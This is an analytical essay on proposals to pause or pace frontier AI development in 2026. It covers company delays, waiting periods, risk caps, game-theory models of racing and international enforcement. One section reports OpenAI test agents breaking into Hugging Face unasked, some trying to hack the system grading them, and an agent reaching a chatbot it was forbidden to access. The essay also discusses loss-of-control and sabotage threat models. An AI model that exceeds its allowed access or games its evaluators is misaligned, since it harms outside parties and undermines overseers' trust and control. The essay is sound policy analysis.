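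The exit condition may also become harder to meet at each threshold, because OpenAI has found that more capable models are harder to monitor. That would be a good reason for the rule, but it would also give a company under commercial pressure a growing incentive to weaken it. Altman and Brockman don't explain who would enforce the limits. The Canadian education researcher Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, thinks that limits which keep evolving amount to no limits. This is a fair criticism of limits that don't yet have a number, but a limit can change and still be a limit, as when officials raise a speed limit after repairing a road.

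### Computing power, old models and a risk cap

In the summer of 2026, more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter asking the American government to support an international effort to develop ways of "pacing" AI, or deliberately controlling how fast it advances. A week later, the forecasters at AI Futures Project, whose scenario Gan used for his calculation, published several ways to do this within the United States. *How to pace the US frontier* starts with a temporary pause in which companies must use all their computing power to serve customers. They could keep earning money but couldn't train new models.

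For a longer slowdown, the group suggests that companies devote at least 70% of their computing power to customers and 25% to safety research, leaving 5% for making models more capable. A regulator would struggle to tell safety research from other research, so companies would have to publish nearly all the code and results from the 25%. Any company that used its safety allowance to improve its models would therefore reveal its discoveries to competitors. However, companies might keep their most valuable methods out of safety experiments, making the experiments less realistic. The group would therefore start with a safety share of about 5% and raise it once the system worked.

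AI Futures suggests instead that a company's research should use only AI models that finished training at least nine months earlier. This would barely slow research if AI progress is slow, because a nine-month-old model would be nearly as good as a new one. The rule would slow research a great deal only if AI is rapidly improving itself, so people who doubt that this will happen have less reason to object. The public would probably also get to use each model before it helped to build its successor, so outsiders could discover problems first.

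The most ambitious option is to cap risk itself, for example at a 1% chance per month that AI permanently takes control from people. Independent assessors with access to each company would estimate the risk for the coming period, and the government would use a weighted average of their estimates. A company could advance quickly when it had good evidence of safety, but would have to withdraw a model it caught trying to sabotage its successor. Reducing the company's computing power would not address the risk from that model.

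One per cent a month is an enormous risk. If three companies each ran it, the chance of a catastrophe would reach 40% in about 17 months. American aviation rules allow a catastrophic failure at most once in a billion flight hours, whereas 1% a month is about 1 in 73,000 an hour. AI Futures proposed the figure only as an improvement on the 75% risk in its full-speed scenario.

The cap also depends on a number that nobody can measure. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, gave no numerical estimate in its report on the risks from AI companies. If one assessor's estimate is 0.1% a month and another's is 5%, their average is 2.55%, and whether development halts depends mostly on who chose the assessors. An unscrupulous government could also use a disputed estimate to punish a company it disliked, which would be harder with a limit on computing power that applied equally to everyone.

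AI Futures is confident that strict limits should start around the time AI becomes so good at programming that companies would sooner fire all their human software engineers than stop using it. Its members' median estimates for when AI will reach this milestone run from 2027 to 2030. In August they disagreed about whether to start strict limits immediately. Waiting until everyone agrees that AI has reached the milestone is risky because it might already have passed more dangerous ones by then. By December the group favoured pausing research on more capable AI as soon as possible. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) preferred limits on computing power to rules based on safety cases.

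### OpenAI stops after incidents

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of a large group of AI agents, models that carry out tasks on a computer with little supervision. The agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for developers to share, though nobody had asked them to. METR later found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. Amodei says they sacrificed themselves for the group and tried to hack the system grading them. Nobody was hurt and the damage was small, but he fears that a similar swarm could take over much of the internet within 6 to 12 months if AI keeps improving at its recent pace.

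OpenAI paused some of the training of its latest models for two weeks in August. In September it paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models. InfoCom, citing TechCrunch, connects the September pause to a series of security incidents. In one, an agent in training accessed a public chatbot it was not supposed to reach. OpenAI said it would resume training once it was confident in its additional safeguards.

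These pauses had clear triggers, and engineers found at least one fault to repair after each incident. But OpenAI didn't notice the July attack in time to prevent it. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, three days after it ended, and OpenAI didn't conclude until 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. That would have been too late if the harm had been irreversible. The September pause also depended on OpenAI's own confidence for its end, which nobody else could check.

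### Anthropic stops without one

On the day Altman and Brockman published their proposal, Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that Anthropic had delayed its next model, moving the start of pre-training, the first and largest stage of training, from November to January. According to the Ukrainian report *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (UNN, 2026), Amodei said that the delay would last at least six weeks, that no security incident had prompted it, and that he would extend it if safety and security had not improved enough by January.

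Anthropic used some of the time to fix more than 18,000 weaknesses in its internal systems. It also moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work and was moving more than 100 others, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). Smaller research projects continued.

techtrenches.dev's sceptical newsletter *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that outsiders saw neither the original date nor any definition of "enough". Anthropic had already told investors in October that it had delayed a training run by more than a month. The newsletter accepts that a delay probably happened, because a false statement to investors carries legal risk, but notes that Anthropic alone decides when the delay ends. Anthropic has let METR's staff examine its models and safety practices, which might help. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes an AI newsletter, argues in *On Dario’s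 Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) that companies have not given such evaluators the full access they promised, partly to protect trade secrets.

The condition for ending a halt would be more convincing if Anthropic published it in advance and someone else judged whether it had been met. For example, the company could promise not to resume training until an outside team had spent a month trying to steal its model and failed. Everyone would then know what had to happen before training resumed, although passing the test wouldn't prove the model safe.

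### Fourteen days, sixty days and nine months

Anthropic is also trying a 14-day waiting period for each model that advances the frontier. During that time, its researchers may study the model and use it for safety work, but not to make future models more capable. Amodei wants a law that requires every leading developer to wait 60 to 90 days and lets an agency extend the period substantially. He compares this to a control rod, which slows the chain reaction in a nuclear reactor.

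The end of a training run is a better trigger than most. The developer knows when it happens, and it comes before the model has helped to build anything. The only condition for ending the wait is a date, so without an extension it ends even if researchers have found something alarming. A law would also have to define how much more capable a model must be for the wait to apply. Otherwise a company could improve its models in steps too small to trigger the wait.

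The wait is meant to keep AI research from becoming too fast for people to follow. But two groups have calculated that it would delay dangerous AI by only a few months. Lifland estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all office work by three and a half to five months. A 14-day wait, if Anthropic kept to it throughout, would postpone the first by about two weeks and the second by about four. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) finds that superintelligence would arrive 126 days later with a 60-day wait and 37 days later with a 14-day wait.

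The delays are this short because researchers keep working during the wait, using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. If research stopped completely for 60 days after each of five new models, the total delay would be 300 days. Both calculations rely on AI Futures' model of AI progress, so their agreement isn't independent confirmation. Still, Amodei's proposal seems likely to provide much less than the "extra year or two" he hoped for in September.

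Lifland estimates that Anthropic's six-week delay slows progress even less, postponing dangerous abilities by only two or three days because other research continues, though he suspects the true figure is slightly higher. The delay may still do more good than months of slower research if it prevents a thief from copying the model. Judged by time alone, the nine-month lag that AI Futures proposed in August is a much stronger measure, since it is three to four and a half times as long as the wait Amodei wants the law to require.

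These waiting periods slow AI development without restricting how capable the models finally become. Altman and Brockman's limit would stop developers from going past a certain level of capability until they had adequate safeguards, however long that took, so it could be far stricter than a 90-day wait. But nobody can apply the limit until somebody has chosen the level, whereas a company can start a 90-day wait tomorrow.

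### Before a warning or after it?

A halt is much easier to agree on after an incident, because engineers know what went wrong and company directors don't have to take anyone's theory on trust. So a small accident can prevent a large one, as long as it comes first and people recognise it.

Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 10% chance of catastrophe, and that four times out of five a smaller accident would come first and lead people to stop in time. Waiting for accidents would then reduce the risk to 2%. If the warning came first only half the time, the remaining risk would be 5%. A more capable model might hide its failures better, so a timely warning could become less likely just as the danger grew. AI Futures similarly argues that assessors applying its risk cap have to look ahead, because judging a company after the event is useless when a single failure is irreversible.

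Halting before any incident avoids this, but such a halt is more likely to be unnecessary and is harder to end. After a break-in, engineers can check whether they have repaired the fault that allowed it. If nothing has gone wrong yet, they have to decide which dangers to look for and how much reassurance they need before resuming.

The two approaches are closer than Anthropic and OpenAI make them look. No incident prompted Anthropic's delay, but Amodei's case for slowing down rests partly on the attack OpenAI's agents carried out in July. He argues that every company should act as though the attack had happened to it, and says that Anthropic has had similar, less severe incidents. Learning from another company's accident is often the best compromise, because the evidence is real and somebody else has suffered the harm, but it works only if companies report their accidents promptly.

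### The case against halting now

Amodei himself is the most prominent critic of a full halt. He calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" because AI has benefits, authoritarian countries might get ahead, and he believes people can build it safely. He objects to treating the odds of disaster as fixed, since developers can change them by training and testing their models carefully. If he is right, developing AI more slowly and with better safeguards could remove most of the risk without giving up the medicines he hopes for.

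Amodei promises that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. Mowshowitz replies that Amodei doesn't explain why he thinks it can be, or how he would find out if he were wrong. This is a serious gap, because the most important halt Anthropic has promised depends on the company changing its mind about this. Lifland doubts that a year or two of careful work would be enough to reduce the risk to a very low level, and thinks it would take many years.

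In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Amodei warned against strict rules that run ahead of the evidence. He argued that lawmakers trying to prevent AI disasters in 2023 or 2024 might have created useless paperwork and missed the real dangers, because nobody knew what form those dangers would take. He thought that AI now needed rules like those for aircraft, and that tougher measures could wait until the danger looked more like that of nuclear materials. Waiting is a sensible way to avoid needless restrictions, but Amodei also thinks that Congress can take several years to act. By November he wanted the government to be able to block training as well as releases. If opinions can change that much in five months, a legislature that waits for clear evidence may act too late.

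Other critics think the alarm is familiar and convenient. The blog post *Anthropic self-improvement, pause* (2026) says that some of the same people worried in 2019 about GPT-2, an OpenAI model that now seems quaint. It adds that a pause would suit Anthropic, which would keep earning billions from its existing models. The newsletter that questioned Anthropic's delay also complains that the same warnings have been repeated since 2019. Bailey's list of failed prophecies and Gans's preference for small experiments also count against a general halt.

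GPT-2 was a false alarm, as critics say, but OpenAI held back the full model for only nine months, so the mistake did little harm. A company's evidence can also be good whatever its motives, and in 2026 the evidence included real break-ins by AI agents. These show that companies can lose control of models they are testing. Justifying an indefinite halt to all training would take evidence that today's models could cause an irreversible catastrophe, which the break-ins don't provide. There is much better evidence for narrower halts, such as stopping a particular training run until engineers have repaired the controls that failed.

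### Who can stop a model?

A company can stop its own model at any time. Governments have less power, and most of it concerns models that companies release.

The European Commission has the clearest authority. Since August 2026 it has been able to enforce the European Union's AI Act against the developers of general-purpose models. It can demand information, examine a model, and require the developer to reduce a serious risk. It can also restrict a model's availability on the European market, or have the model withdrawn or recalled. A developer that refuses faces a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

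This power works best when a company offers a model to Europeans and runs it on its own computers. It does little about copies people have already downloaded, or a model that a company in California uses only for its own research. Recursive self-improvement would happen in that kind of internal research.

The United States has no comparable federal law. Business Standard notes that laws in California and New York require large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, but don't limit how quickly models can improve themselves. Amodei's June proposal would have let the government block a model's release if outside tests showed unacceptable risks in cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control or automated research. His November proposal extends this power to training and internal use. He wants a well-defined procedure to prevent arbitrary or secret decisions.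 Lifland supports the power but still expects people to dispute the judgements, because the science of measuring these risks is so weak.

AI Futures believes the American government could already make companies slow down, though some of its proposals might need approval from Congress. It mentions the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct private industry for national defence, as a possible way to control the supply of computing power. Nobody has used the law to stop a company from training an AI model, so a president who tried would probably have to defend the order in court.

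## Does a halt make sense if rivals carry on?

Bostrom's and Jones's planners decide for everyone, but real companies and governments decide separately. A halt that would benefit them all may harm a company or government that halts alone.

Suppose the side that first builds a safe technology gains 100 and the other side loses 100, because the winner can dominate the loser. If the technology is dangerous, each side loses 1,000, whoever builds it. If both sides proceed, they are equally likely to build it first. The table shows one side's expected gain or loss.

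| | 5% chance of danger | 20% chance of danger |
|---|---|---|
| Both halt | 0 | 0 |
| Only this side proceeds | 45 | −120 |
| Only the rival proceeds | −145 | −280 |
| Both proceed | −50 | −200 |

At 5%, each side does better by proceeding, whatever the other does, so both proceed and expect to lose 50, although both would prefer a joint halt. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. At 20%, each side wants to halt if the other halts and to proceed if the other proceeds. This is a stag hunt, named after hunters who can catch a stag together but will chase rabbits if they doubt the others will help.

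The forum post *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* argues that the AI race becomes a stag hunt once the danger is high enough. With these payoffs, the threshold is 1/11, or about 9%, the same as for a government with no rivals deciding whether to halt. Above it, neither side would want to break an agreement it trusted the other to keep. But both sides have to believe the danger is that high. One reader of the post also pointed out that a leader who hopes superintelligence will save him from ageing may value winning far more.

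Halting alone has the worst result in both columns, but the table assumes that the rival's technology is equally dangerous with or without competition. Suppose that a rival with nobody to beat took more care, and the danger fell from 20% to 10%. Halting alone would then be worth

0.9 × (−100) + 0.1 × (−1,000) = −190

which is slightly better than the −200 from racing.

### How competition affects care

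In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman modelled this effect as a race between n teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random ability between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest ability minus safety wins. Its AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A rival's success is worth 1 − e, where e measures the enmity between teams. If e is 1, a team thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

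Suppose no team knows anyone's ability, including its own. All the teams then choose the same s, and each has a 1/n chance of winning. A team that reduces its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/µ. Winning is worth s × e more than watching a rival win, so the team gains εse/µ. But it might have won anyway, so the cut also costs it ε/n in extra risk. Teams stop cutting when the gain equals the cost, at

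s = µ / (en)

or at 1 if that is lower. More teams and more enmity both reduce safety. A larger µ increases it, because ability then matters more than cutting corners.

The table gives the chance of disaster when µ is 2, worked out from the paper's formulas.

| What the teams know | Two teams, e = 1 | Five teams, e = 1 | Five teams, e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's ability | 0% | 60% | 20% |
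| Their own ability | 33% | 67% | 44% |
| Everyone's ability | 42% | 67% | 45% |

The race is safest when the teams know nothing about anyone's ability, including their own. A team that knows it is weak takes more risks to make up for it. If everyone's ability is public, the strongest team always wins, but its safety level can be no higher than its lead over the second team divided by e. With a lead of 0.3 and an e of 1, the safety level is 0.3 and the chance of disaster is 70%.

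More teams can also make the race safer when each team knows only its own ability and ability matters a great deal. In that case only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many others. When µ is 10 and e is 1, the chance of disaster is about 1.3% with two teams and 0.5% with five.

### Racing for a prize that nobody should want

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, study firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches or surpasses people at a wide range of mental tasks. They assume that each firm divides limited resources between speed and safety, that firms see enormous value in being first, and that unsafe AGI could cause a catastrophe. Under these assumptions, each firm spends a larger share on speed as more firms enter the race, so AGI arrives sooner and is more dangerous.

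When more than a critical number of firms are racing to build AGI, they keep going even though achieving it has a negative expected value for them. In the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, Dziuda explains that a catastrophe would hurt a firm whether or not it had taken part, so it may as well try to win. For example, suppose there is a 10% chance of a catastrophe that costs every firm 1,000, and one firm's withdrawal wouldn't change that chance. A firm that stays out expects to lose 100. If it joins nine others and has a one-in-ten chance of winning a prize of 100 when there is no catastrophe, it expects to lose only 91. All ten firms therefore race, although they would have lost nothing if they had all halted.

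In the same model, a firm has one reason to slow down alone. If it can convince its rivals that it has committed to a slower and safer path, they should slow down too, because they have less to fear from being careful. A delay that the firm can cancel at any time is unlikely to convince them.

### When two firms can hold back

Armstrong's teams choose their level of safety once, whereas the two firms in Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) can change speed at any time and respond to each other. Safety research advances at a fixed rate, slower than the firms' top speed. If the more advanced firm gets ahead of safety research, both firms risk a catastrophe that would permanently end their profits. They can race at top speed or pace themselves, advancing only as fast as safety research does.

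Suppose developing at top speed raises a firm's own profits by 20% a year and lowers its rival's by 10%, and safety research advances at half that speed. (The numbers are invented, and the hazard is constant once the firms are ahead of safety research.) If both firms race, their profits grow by about 10% a year, compared with 5% if both slow to the speed of safety research. Racing therefore adds 5 points of growth, so the firms will race if the hazard is below 5% a year. But a firm that slows down while its rival races gives up half of the 20%, or 10 points, so it will slow down only if the hazard is above 10% a year.

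Between 5% and 10%, either outcome can last. Both firms would prefer to pace themselves, but neither can bring that about by slowing down if the other is determined to race. In one of the paper's examples, a leader that slows down against such a rival loses about 1.5% of the value of its future profits, a small loss but enough to keep it racing.

When pacing works, the leader waits for the other firm to catch up, and then they advance together. A leader already too far ahead of safety research won't wait, because it would have to give up too much growth while the danger continued. Companies that want to hold back together therefore have a reason to agree early.

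Secrecy makes pacing harder, because a firm that can develop an AI model internally for months before anyone sees it can build a large lead before its rival responds. At intermediate levels of danger, pacing can last only if the rival finds out soon enough. Information therefore helps sustain pacing, whereas Armstrong and his colleagues found that it makes a race more dangerous. The results differ because their teams could use information only to decide how many corners to cut, while these firms can use it to catch a rival cheating and respond. The later model is a better guide to a halt that has to last for months.

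It also makes the strong assumptions that there are only two firms, that they know the hazard, and that they count a disaster only as lost profit. In the example, the firms would tolerate nearly a 5% annual chance of disaster because they ignore what everyone else would lose. If they cared about those losses too, pacing would be easier to sustain.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) concludes more bleakly that a catastrophe shared by everyone doesn't deter racing at all, however large it is. In that model a player suffers the loss whoever causes it, so the loss cancels out when the player compares going first with going second. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the leader can reduce the danger by stopping because no one else is as advanced, but a company with a rival one month behind can do little to reduce it that way.

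### One mistaken group is enough

A halt can fail even without a race. Groups that care only about the common good may still disagree about whether a technology is safe, and the most optimistic group can go ahead without the others. *The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013) gives the example of Thomas Austin, a landowner who released a few rabbits in Australia in 1859. Many other people could have done so but had not. The rabbits soon overran large areas of farmland.

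Suppose a technology is dangerous, and each of ten groups independently has a 10% chance of wrongly judging it safe. The chance that at least one proceeds is

1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.65

or about 65%, although each group is right nine times out of ten. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites a 2020 survey that counted 72 AGI projects in 37 countries. With 72 independent groups, the chance would be above 99.9%. Real groups read much of the same research and tend to make the same mistakes, which brings the figure down. If all ten always agreed, it would be 10%.

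Bostrom and his colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", under which groups share their evidence and, if they still disagree, defer to a collective decision such as a vote or a law. If the ten groups went ahead only when at least six of them judged the technology safe, the chance of a mistake would fall to about 1 in 7,000. A group can also correct for the curse by itself, because if no other group thinks the technology is safe, it should suspect that it is wrong. *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* similarly argues that the curse doesn't affect every decision-maker.

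Requiring everyone's consent to proceed causes the opposite mistake. If the technology is safe, and each of ten groups independently has a 10% chance of wrongly vetoing it, the chance of a needless halt is 65%. A treaty for a worldwide halt has the same weakness if every country must join, because it can fail if one country misjudges the danger.

According to *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, Bostrom and his colleagues concede that history doesn't clearly support their principle. Some people who defied a consensus were right, and conformity would have stopped them too. The principle is most useful when a mistake would be irreversible, since a society can recover from many other failed experiments.

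### Would a rival take the lead?

The most common objection to a halt is that someone less careful will get ahead. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* warns that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if falling behind a rival seemed worse.

AI Futures Project estimates that the United States leads China by four to eight months, but that China would need about a year to catch up if American companies stopped. China's developers make much of their progress by training on the outputs of American models and using American methods, so a halt in the United States would slow them as well. If China came close to overtaking, American companies could resume. American companies are also poorly protected against foreign spies, so a faster race might give China better models to steal. Using a pause to improve security could leave the United States with a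 larger lead later.

On these estimates, a pause of a few months would not give China the lead, but a halt of several years would. The estimates are forecasters' judgements, so the government would need to notice quickly if China was catching up. A long pause now would also use up time that might be more valuable later, when models are more dangerous. In Armstrong's model, the leading team can take only as much care as its lead allows, so American companies that used their whole lead on today's models would have none left for later ones.

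A treaty could provide more time, perhaps years or decades in AI Futures' view, but it would take longer to negotiate. Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, doubts that restraint always requires one. Countries have largely avoided genetically altering babies without any explicit agreement, although doing so might have made them more competitive. She also notes that people everywhere avoid eating sand because hardly anyone wants to. If governments became convinced that advanced AI would probably destroy them, that would be reason enough to hold back. But few of them believe this now, and AI is already profitable.

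### Computing power and ideas that pile up

Companies may keep buying chips during a pause, and researchers will keep having ideas. When the pause ends, they could use both at once. If the computing power used to train the best models normally doubles every six months, then after a year's pause the next model could use four times as much as the last. Developers would skip the model in between and miss any warning signs they might have seen in it.

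AI Futures calls the unused computing power "dry tinder" and fears that progress would be extremely fast if an international agreement collapsed. Letting companies use their chips to serve customers wouldn't solve the problem, because the companies could switch them back to training. For an international halt, the group has proposed that each side be able to destroy the other's computing power if the agreement breaks down. That might deter cheating, but it would also give both sides a way to start a conflict by mistake.

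A less drastic answer is to end the halt gradually. A government could let companies double their largest training run every six months, as they did before the halt, instead of quadrupling it on the first day. It could also limit how many chips they accumulate. These measures suit a planned restart, but a halt that ends because somebody broke the rules is unlikely to end gradually. The objection is therefore strongest against a long halt with weak enforcement, and weaker against a short, early pause like the one in Gan's scenario.

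### Would enforcement take a surveillance state?

On a panel in November 2026, Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, called for an indefinite pause on the largest training runs. He said he used to prefer narrower technical rules, but that companies had blocked them for years. Constantin (2026), in *Dan Hendrycks calls for a pause on frontier AI*, reports that Hendrycks would exempt specialised models, such as voice models and AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. Companies could still sell access to their existing models and work on their security. Max Hodak, who co-founded the brain-implant company Neuralink, objected on the same panel that enforcing a ban on training would take "an exhaustive surveillance state".

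Hendrycks's exemptions partly address this. A rule that applied only to the largest training runs would not affect a student training a small model at home. The largest runs require data centres full of specialised chips, which are much easier to monitor than people. AI Futures suggests placing auditors inside companies, protecting whistleblowers and, for agreements between countries, monitoring the network connections in data centres. AI systems could do some of the auditing and then have their memories erased, so that nobody learns more about a company's customers than necessary.

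Hodak's objection becomes stronger the longer a pause lasts. As training methods improve, inspectors would have to keep lowering the limit and watch smaller data centres, and eventually perhaps ordinary businesses. An indefinite pause therefore needs some restriction on how far monitoring can spread, whereas a one-year pause might end before this became a problem. Governments would also have to find undeclared data centres, which is hard in another country without its cooperation.

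### Who profits from a halt?

Fudenberg and Koh cite critics who warn that government intervention would mainly protect established companies and their profits. A company with a popular model could keep selling it during a halt, while a newcomer would have nothing to sell. This suspicion is hard to dismiss because the race models imply that fewer competitors are usually safer. Bueno de Mesquita and Dziuda's proposals include limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain, which would benefit the remaining companies.

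Bueno de Mesquita suggests that companies may have another selfish reason to support industry-wide rules, since common limits reduce the pressure to sacrifice safety to keep up with rivals. This would explain why executives warn about AI while spending billions on it. It doesn't show which of them are sincere, because a company that only wanted protection from competitors would ask for much the same rules.

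The details of the rule are better evidence of whom it favours than anyone's motives are. A cap on the most capable models mainly restricts the leader and lets others catch up, as in Fudenberg and Koh's model, while requiring every developer to buy an expensive licence mainly restricts newcomers. If a halt does protect established companies, a government could limit their prices or tax their extra profits without ending the halt.

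### What the American and Chinese governments want

Neither the American nor the Chinese government supported a halt in autumn 2026. When American executives called for slower development in September, President Trump said the United States was leading China and he wanted to keep it that way. "Whoever wins AI, wins," he told reporters, according to TechRadar's *Pacing The Frontier*. China's foreign ministry dismissed the calls as "fearmongering", and its spokesman said confrontation and "malicious competition" would disrupt the global governance of AI. Amodei's essay may have encouraged that response, since it argued for slowing down but also described a Chinese lead as a grave danger to the world.

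Later that month, Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, agreed to start a dialogue about AI and open a channel for reporting serious incidents. According to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), the White House called the talks the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", using Trump's preferred name for AI, while China's State Council called them the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". Both said the two sides would discuss risks and benefits and hold their next exchange in or before November. Trump also said at the time that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

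On 10 November the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said a meeting between Trump and Xi in Shenzhen the following week would advance the dialogue. He expected the two countries to share methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping people in control of them. He also warned against illusions about the countries' differences and said their interests would not always coincide.

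Shared testing methods could help the two governments agree on how dangerous AI is, which a stag hunt requires. The incident channel could give both an earlier warning of accidents like the attack on Hugging Face. But each government would report its own accidents, so neither could use the channel to find out whether the other is secretly training a more capable model.
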